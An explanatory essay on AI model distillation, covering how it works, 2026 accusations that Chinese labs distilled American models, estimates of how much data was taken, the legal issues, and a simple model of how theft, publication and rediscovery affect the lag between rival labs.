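At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the original form of the method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Training minimises the loss

L_prob = −Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log q_t(v)

Here t is a position in the answer, v is a token in the vocabulary, p_t(v) is the probability the teacher gives that token at that position, and q_t(v) is the student's. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

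The simpler method uses only the text:

L_text = −Σ_t log q_t(y_t)

where y_t is the token the teacher actually wrote. This is the same loss that developers use when they train a model on ordinary text.

Suppose the teacher gives "so" a 70% probability of being the next word, "therefore" 20% and "hence" 10%. The first loss trains the student on all three probabilities at once, while the second trains it on only one word per answer, most often "so". With the second loss, the developers would need many answers to the same prompt for the student to learn the proportions. Averaged over enough answers, the two losses are the same, but an outsider has to pay for every answer.

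Outsiders usually have to use the second loss. Companies that sell access to a model don't give customers the probabilities they would need for the first, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can read off every probability, but a student with a different vocabulary from its teacher's still can't use the first loss directly.

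### What a student can and can't learn

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, lists four ways developers can use a teacher model. The teacher can write new training material, spell out its reasoning step by step, clean up existing data, or grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. When it only grades, the student doesn't train on the teacher's own solutions.

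A student model trained with these methods can learn skills such as writing code or using a search tool, as well as complete worked solutions to hard problems. It also learns style, sometimes including the teacher's name. After Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, people shared a screenshot in which the model called itself Claude.

The teacher's answers don't show how many layers it has, what data its developers used or how they kept the training run stable. The student's running costs depend on its own architecture, however efficient the teacher is. A laboratory that relies on distillation therefore gains abilities without learning how they were produced, and may need a newer teacher for its next improvement. Safeguards may not transfer either, especially filters that run as separate programs.

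### The accusations

The first prominent case involved DeepSeek's R1 model. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, security researchers at Microsoft saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, the White House adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models.

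During peer review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that its base model had been trained on AI-written text from the web. Outsiders can't check either account without the companies' records.

Anthropic published more detailed figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek.

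According to Anthropic, MiniMax mostly targeted Claude's coding and tool use. When a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It described this evidence only in general terms and did not publish the records in its post.

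In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. The accusation covers 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another American think tank.

Moonshot has faced the most accusations since then. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, claimed that it had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). Moonshot denied this. In Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026), researchers said there was no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. K3 appeared on 16 July, little more than a month after Anthropic announced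 Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks this left too little time for Fable 5's outputs to have contributed much to K3's training.

On 30 September OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports much smaller numbers than Anthropic did. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and later found related activity among more than 15,000 users. OpenAI did not know whether one group was behind all of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* says the attempts were not necessarily successful,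 and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot. The two busiest days, 24 and 25 July, came more than a week after Moonshot presented K3, so anything the operators collected then could only have helped later work.

Anthropic, OpenAI and American officials all say that the operators disguised who they were and looked for ways around the companies' safeguards.

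### Is distillation the core of their strategy?

The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest claim in a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

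The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much the companies used American models, not how much their own models improved as a result. The agencies may have secret evidence of how much the models improved, though they don't describe any.

Some of the details are also hard to reconcile with the dates. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, the model that made it famous, the following month. At least eight of the twelve came out after that, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out even after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. If so, their list is weak evidence of how DeepSeek trained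 the original R1.

The corresponding list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Learning from that model is a different kind of conduct from opening false accounts to use Claude.

Officials in Beijing have called American companies' accusations groundless, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Reuters reported this exchange in an investigation that The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models had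 narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, saying distillation was one of several causes, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### What outsiders have been able to check

SCSP warns that nobody outside the companies has verified the numbers of exchanges and accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own traffic, so they are well placed to know how many suspicious requests they received. Outsiders have more reason to want proof of who sent the requests and what the recipients did with the answers.

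Chinese developers' own accounts are the best public evidence that they distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

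These papers show that the practice is common and that at least one major company has used it, but not how much it contributed to any company's best model. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation for industry but do not tell companies to distil American models.

Another approach is to look for traces of the teacher model in the student's answers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed Kimi K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is fairly good evidence that text written by Claude was in K3's training data. The analysis can't show whether the text got there through a deliberate campaign, through data Moonshot bought from somebody else, or through conversations people had posted on the web.

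Lee, Zhou and colleagues made this kind of test more systematic in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They looked for models that contradicted themselves about who had made them, and measured how similar different models' answers were. By these measures, most well-known models showed high levels of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao, which is from the Chinese company ByteDance. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* notes that Alibaba's Qwen-Max, Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 ranked at or near the top for distillation. But similar answers can also come from similar training data, and the test doesn't show whether the student model's developers had permission.

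Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in July that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A deliberate watermark would be much stronger evidence than a shared style. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know what the marks were and how investigators tested for them.

### How much data the alleged campaigns would have produced

Lambert compared Anthropic's figures with the data that developers use in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model imitates good answers. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Moonshot and MiniMax together had about 16.4 million exchanges, so the total is

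16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens
16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

which he gives as roughly 150 to 400 billion. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, had about 20 billion tokens. The table applies his assumption to each company.

| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Tokens | Compared with Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.08–0.19 times |
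| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 14–36 times |

If these estimates are about right, MiniMax and Alibaba collected more than enough to fill an ordinary fine-tuning set, and Interconnects accepts that this much data could meaningfully improve a model. Under the same assumption, OpenAI's 16,000 suspicious requests would contain at most 0.4 billion tokens, or 2% of Olmo 3's set.

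CNAS argues that even a third of what the three companies took would exceed R1's fine-tuning data by "orders of magnitude", using an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1. A third of Lambert's range is about 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times that estimate, which is roughly one order of magnitude. Anthropic also attributed only a small part of the total to DeepSeek, which dividing by three obscures.

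Even DeepSeek's share could equal a quarter or a half of R1's fine-tuning data if its exchanges were as long as Lambert assumes. They were probably shorter, because asking a model to grade an answer takes much less text than a long coding session. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total 0.15 billion tokens, about 2% of R1's set. Lambert expects DeepSeek's use of Claude to have had a negligible effect on its next model.

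The token counts for the other companies may also be too high. Coding assistants resend much of the same material with every request, so part of the total would be repetition, and developers discard many of the answers. But Anthropic counted only the campaigns it detected, which could make the counts too low.

### Experiments with student models

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models and published the results, so this is one of the clearest tests of what distillation can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the scores. MATH and the AIME both consist of mathematics problems.

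| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics, although R1 has 671 billion parameters in total. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but little of its score on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions on which guessing alone would give 25%. A single benchmark can therefore make distillation look much more or much less effective than it is.

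DeepSeek also tried training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size. For a model of that size, copying a strong teacher worked better than learning by trial and error. But DeepSeek was distilling its own model and had the complete reasoning text, which Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep from their customers.

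OpenAI has since studied how much the hidden reasoning adds. In an internal experiment that it described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026, researchers trained two students from the same pretrained model. One learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other from what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. The researchers then tested both on cybersecurity tasks.

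The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after fine-tuning. After a further round of reinforcement learning, it stayed ahead only when the researchers let it use the most compute they tested, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). With less compute, the other student did better. Hiding the reasoning therefore seems to protect OpenAI somewhat, but a competitor can get much of the benefit from ordinary answers. Both students learned from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how well a student would have done without one.

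An Epoch AI essay offers a low-confidence guess that distillation can reduce the compute a laboratory needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten. One reason is that Olmo 3, which used distillation along with other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Another is that OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. These examples show different savings, one in training tokens and the other in model size, so the guess could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

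### How much would Chinese laboratories lose without it?

The most direct way to measure how much distillation helps a frontier model would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. Analysts therefore base their arguments on how training works and how the companies behave.

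Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, calls the effect "oversold". Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils other models. He argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a first idea of how to reason, and that most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In that stage the model has to learn from its own attempts, so a rival's outputs are little use as training text. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already learned to reason this way without any examples, though less efficiently.

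CNAS replies that the two stages reinforce each other, because a model with a better start can solve more of the problems in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's method compares 16 answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing if all of them are wrong. If a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. If distillation raises its success rate to 10%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. A model can still improve without distillation, but it needs many more attempts, which use compute that Chinese companies are short of.

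A laboratory could also pay people to write the examples. Beren notes that American laboratories spend billions of dollars on worked solutions from mathematicians, doctors and other experts. He thinks China could build the same industry quickly, and that companies there distil because it is cheaper and easier. CNAS sees the small size of China's industry as a sign that companies depend on distillation. Both could be right, since a company that can get the answers cheaply has little reason to pay experts.

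CNAS also argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to this much trouble for nothing. Their effort is good evidence that they find distillation useful, but weaker evidence that they need it, because buying answers costs far less than building a data centre and would be worth doing even for a modest gain.

Lambert's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, published in Interconnected, predicts that losing access to rivals' models would be a temporary setback, and worst for independent laboratories, since large technology companies have plenty of data of their own. This seems more plausible than the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese development. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published designs and training methods that they could not have got from Claude's answers, and other laboratories have used them. Lambert also thinks distillation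 is becoming less important as laboratories do more reinforcement learning, though it can still help a laboratory a lot in a field where it has little experience.

A distilled model isn't always worse than its teacher. The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that unauthorised distillation does not reproduce the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied a day later, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM-5.1. A student can surpass its teacher if developers add their own reinforcement learning after it has caught up, or combine what it learns from several teachers.

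### Breach of contract, theft or normal practice?

Distillation itself is legal, but the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models without permission, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China. On Anthropic's account, the accused companies broke these terms. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a laboratory that bought its answers from a reseller might say that it never agreed. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits when *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered the February accusations.

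Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether distillation can also be theft of a trade secret. A company would have trouble claiming that an answer it sells to any paying customer is secret. Its claim is stronger for hidden reasoning, which it deliberately keeps from customers. Reverse engineering a secret is lawful, but the federal statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire one, and opening accounts under false names might count as misrepresentation.

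An American appeals court considered a similar problem in a 2020 case about life insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a single quote on the plaintiff's website, but the defendants used a program to collect millions of them. The court held that taking enough quotes in this way could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. An AI company could argue that millions of answers reveal something about its model that a few do not. It would still have to persuade a court that a model's abilities are the kind of information the law protects.

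Copyright offers less help, because OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights the company has in the outputs. Prosecutors could instead bring charges of unauthorised computer access, which may fit the use of false credentials better than a trade secret charge, according to Just Security. They would find it hard to bring any defendants in China to trial.

The US Commerce Department can restrict exports to a company without a conviction if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests. Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. For a company that depends on American chips, whether officials call its distillation theft could therefore matter more than whether a court would.

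American laboratories and academics, like Chinese companies, have trained models on other developers' outputs. The American laboratory Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It was allowed to because Kimi is an open model. Lambert recalls that American academics used to worry about breaking the terms of service when they trained on outputs from commercial models, and says that nobody took action against the smaller developers who did.

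Critics also accuse the American laboratories of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on other people's writing without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Just Security responds that American courts can hold laboratories liable for copyright infringement, and that the distillation campaigns used tens of thousands of false accounts to get round access restrictions. This distinction between the methods is reasonable, but it doesn't give an AI company a stronger moral claim to its model's answers than authors have to their books.

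CNAS limits its definition of "adversarial distillation" to work done for foreign adversaries or entities under their jurisdiction or direction. An American start-up that opened false accounts to copy Claude would break the same terms of service without meeting the definition. According to Reuters, Chinese developers have asked their own regulator in recent months how to tell ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its outputs for training.

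## Comparing the routes: how much each one speeds progress

Counting papers and convictions doesn't show whether publication or theft matters more. Researchers post thousands of AI papers every month, but most contain nothing that a frontier laboratory needs. American courts have convicted very few people of stealing AI secrets, though most successful thieves are probably never tried. One stolen training recipe could help a rival more than a year of preprints, or not help at all if its owner was about to publish it.

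A more useful measure of a route is how much later a rival would have had an idea without it, with the other routes still open. Stealing an idea a week before it appears in a paper gains the rival only a week, however serious the crime.

### A simple model of the wait

Suppose one laboratory has a useful idea and a rival doesn't. Give each route a yearly rate r, the average number of times a year it would deliver an idea of this kind. A route with a rate of 1 would take a year on average if it were the only one, and a route with a rate of 0.5 would take two years. If the rates stay constant and the routes work independently, the average wait in years until the first delivery is

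W = 1/R, where R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

If s is the rate for theft, the delay that theft removes is

D = 1/(R − s) − 1/R

Nobody has measured these rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Publication, staff moves and rediscovery each have a rate of 1, and theft has a rate of 0.5. Rediscovery here includes whatever the rival works out from a released model. R is 3.5, so the rival waits 12/3.5, or about 3.4 months. Without theft it would wait 12/3, or 4.0 months, so theft saves it about 0.6 months. By the same calculation, publication saves it about 1.4 months.

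If the laboratory stops publishing, theft shortens the wait from 6.0 months to 4.8. This saving of 1.2 months is twice what theft saved when the laboratory was publishing, although the thieves are no more active.

| Invented case | Publication | Staff moves | Rediscovery | Theft | Wait with theft | Wait without theft | Theft saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All routes open | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.4 months | 4.0 months | 0.6 months |
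| No publication | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.8 months | 6.0 months | 1.2 months |
| Closely guarded idea that is hard to find | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| No publication, theft every night | 0 | 1 | 1 | 365 | 1 day | 6.0 months | Almost 6 months |

Theft shortens the wait by a percentage equal to its share of the total rate, which is 14% in the first row, 20% in the second and 50% in the third. The last row shows the most that theft could achieve. Even a thief who copied everything every night could save the rival only the time it would otherwise have waited, so the value of theft depends heavily on how fast the lawful routes are.

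### Where the model is too simple

The routes aren't fully independent. A rival that can no longer read a laboratory's papers may try harder to hire that laboratory's researchers. Closing one route then speeds up another, and a model that treats the routes as independent overstates the delay. It can also understate the delay, because a laboratory that stops publishing may let fewer of its own staff see the work, which slows several routes at once.

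The rates needn't be constant either. Google DeepMind reportedly delays some papers by six months. If a laboratory always published after exactly that long, the average wait would be

W = (1 − e^(−λT))/λ

where T is the embargo in years, here 0.5, and λ is the combined rate of the other routes. With the earlier rates for staff moves, rediscovery and theft, the wait is again about 3.4 months. Without theft it is about 3.8, so theft saves only 0.4 months instead of 0.6. A fixed publication date rules out the very long waits that make theft most valuable.

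Ideas also differ in value, and a thief can choose what to take. Across ten ideas, nine like the one in the table's first row and one like the closely guarded idea in the third, theft saves an average of 1.7 months per idea. But if the guarded idea is worth as much as the other nine together, the average weighted by value is 6.3 months. The East German evidence, in which a few high-quality reports accounted for most of the benefit, suggests that differences in value can be large.

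Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the rival must also have the means to use the idea. The benefit also depends on when the idea arrives. If a laboratory starts a major training run every six months, getting an idea 0.6 months sooner makes no difference about nine times in ten. About one time in ten, the idea arrives just before a run starts instead of just after, so the laboratory can use it six months sooner.

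Leaks fit the model fairly well because they are a kind of unplanned publication, but distillation doesn't, because it passes on abilities without the ideas that produced them.

### How far behind rivals are

The best data on actual lags compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models were on average four months behind. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. They measured this with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results to allow for uncertainty. An open model counted as level if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When the researchers instead required its best-estimate score to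 be higher, the lag grew to six months. An earlier analysis put the lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The true gap may be larger, partly because developers of open models seem to tune them more closely to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private benchmarks often access open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

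*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cybersecurity. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind.

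Later results were less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026 for the newer GLM-5.3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test based on 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Moonshot's K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive tasks but much worse than the leading American models.

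In the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) timed how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. For reasoning models it took 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 to DeepSeek's updated R1 in May 2025. For agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. These times are 44% and 29% shorter than for reasoning models, which is less than the halving with each generation that they describe. They also chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste.

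The leading laboratories overtake one another quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year, a record according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed 17 times, and models have typically kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A company can also lose the lead to its own next model, so the seven-week figure doesn't measure how long a competitor needs to catch up.

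Ideas spread quickly in other industries too. In a survey of 100 American companies published in 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and within about a year knew in detail how the result worked. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations instead and gives much longer typical lags between companies, 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology. Citations are a slow measure because they appear only after somebody has used an idea and written about the result.

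| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open models on a general index, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Open models on cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open models on cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models matching the first reasoning model | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open models matching early agents | 4.8–6 months |
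| Mansfield | Details of new industrial products and processes, 1985 | About 12 months |

Of these, only Mansfield's survey measures the spread of knowledge directly, but its averages don't show how much theft contributed.

### Why a lag in models is not a lag in ideas

Two laboratories can have the same idea on the same day and release models that use it a year apart. Suppose the follower gets an idea d months after the leader. Each laboratory then takes b months to build a model with it and holds the finished model for h months before release. The lag between the two releases is

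L = d + (b_follower − b_leader) + (h_follower − h_leader)

Labs can hold a trained model for months before releasing it. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable.

The same gap between releases can reflect quite different lags in ideas. For example, a leader might hold a finished model for 3.7 months, and a follower might release its own as soon as it was finished, four months after the leader's release. If both took equally long to build their models, the follower got the idea 7.7 months late. If the follower needed three months more because it had fewer chips, it got the idea only 4.7 months late. Better training data can also shorten the time to build a model, and distillation can let a follower match the leader's score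 without ever learning the idea.

DeepSeek released the first version of its reasoning model R1 four months after o1-preview, so DeepSeek had the main idea behind such models by then at the latest. But in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 was still 12.1 points behind the best model of the period, on a scale where that model scores 100. DeepSeek needed four more months to close the gap.

Anthropic may have reproduced the idea much faster. An essay from Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If the rumour is true, Anthropic had the idea about five months before it released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

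### The argument that secrets matter greatly

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had complained about the company's security, made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, which compounds to 10 over two years and 100 over four. American laboratories that kept several years of insights to themselves would therefore have an advantage equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he thought American limits on chip exports made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese laboratories.

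Until a few years earlier, he wrote, laboratories had published such gains and everybody had shared in them. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing them, so he expected a few American companies to pull far ahead. He also expected the usual method, training larger models on more text, to fail as the supply of text ran out. Laboratories were working on ways around this "data wall", such as reinforcement learning and text written by models. He thought a country without these inventions would be stuck.

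Aschenbrenner saw security as the weak point. He claimed that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some talked about them at parties. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. He thought China could use them well because it might be able to build very large data centres faster than the United States. A leak would eliminate the one- or two-year lead that he thought the United States needed for safety precautions.

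He anticipated the objection that tight security slows research. He argued that if it slowed every American laboratory by 10%, the country would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage, but if everything leaked immediately, it would keep none. A company that tightened security alone would lose ground to its American competitors, so he wanted all of them to accept the same restrictions.

Much of this depends on how long China would have waited without the leak. Aschenbrenner assumes that publication contributes almost nothing and that rediscovery is slow. If rivals would have found most of the same ideas within a year, a lab can't build up years of secrets, and stealing them can't be worth 100 times the compute.

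Aschenbrenner's historical example does involve slow rediscovery. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, found that graphite could probably slow the neutrons in a nuclear reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The following year Walther Bothe, in Germany, measured graphite incorrectly and concluded that it wouldn't work. Aschenbrenner argues that this mistake led the German bomb project to choose a fatally wrong approach, because its scientists had no published result to check Bothe's against. Some historians think the error mattered less, since German officials also had evidence that purer graphite would work.

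In *Security Forecast*, which accompanies the detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) tried to quantify the danger. He considers the ten kilobytes of text, a few pages, that would be most useful to a rival each month. Dean counts a laboratory as secure against a given class of attacker if it has a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of this text. The weights of a leading model take up about two terabytes. Dean describes the secrets as about a million times smaller, but by his own figures the ratio is two billion.

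Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to such secrets in 2024, rising to about 2,000 in 2026. He assumes that 0.5% of them were spies or acting under pressure in 2024, and that the share peaks at 1% in 2026. That would mean about five people in 2024 and 20 in 2026. The 2024 rate is roughly the one he gives for the American atomic bomb project. These figures are guesses, though he drew on anonymous polls of security professionals for parts of the forecast.

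In Dean's scenario, even with 20 people passing on secrets, China stays about six months behind until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the best American model. His forecast implies that stolen ideas help a rival avoid falling further behind but are not enough to close the gap.

### The argument that secrets matter less

Some insights are useful only briefly, which limits what a rival can gain by stealing them. If an idea stays useful for six months and the rival would have found it independently after five, stealing it on the first day gives the rival five extra months of use, which may still be valuable but is not a permanent advantage.

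The Epoch AI essay adds that ideas can't make up for a large shortage of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. The larger company already has the idea being copied, so copying it closes such a gap only if the idea helps the smaller company more.

Suppose the leader has ten units of compute and the follower has one. If the leader finds an insight that makes its compute ten times as effective, its lead in effective compute grows from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. If the follower then steals the insight, the ratio returns to 10 to 1. The theft cancels the advantage the leader gained from the secret, as Aschenbrenner feared, but the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute, as the essay argues.

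The gap can also be converted into time. If effective compute at the frontier grows about fourteenfold a year, a g-fold gap corresponds to ln(g)/ln(14) years, or about 10.5 months for a tenfold gap and 21 months for a hundredfold one. Most of the measured lags are shorter than 10.5 months, so chips alone can't explain them. Followers may also have gained from published ideas, their own inventions, distillation, theft or tuning to the benchmarks, but the calculation can't separate these.

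Copying ideas also takes time and compute. A company that learns a rival's method on the day of release must still train a new model, which the essay suggests might take three months, and the leader keeps making progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so any copying they have done has not let them skip their own research.

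It is harder to measure how fast rivals rediscover ideas, but there is a good example outside language models. At the end of 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but disclosed only the outline of its design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team published its results in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. Waiting for DeepMind's paper would not have delayed the academics, but they had recovered much of AlphaFold 2's ability without it.

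### How the two arguments have fared

Aschenbrenner's 24-month forecast ended in June 2026. One of the breakthroughs he had in mind, reinforcement learning that goes beyond imitating text, reached China well within that time, so he was right about the timing. But the public record of o1 and R1 points to the idea spreading lawfully, through OpenAI's own announcement and DeepSeek's independent work, and so far there is no good evidence that China needed a leak to get it.

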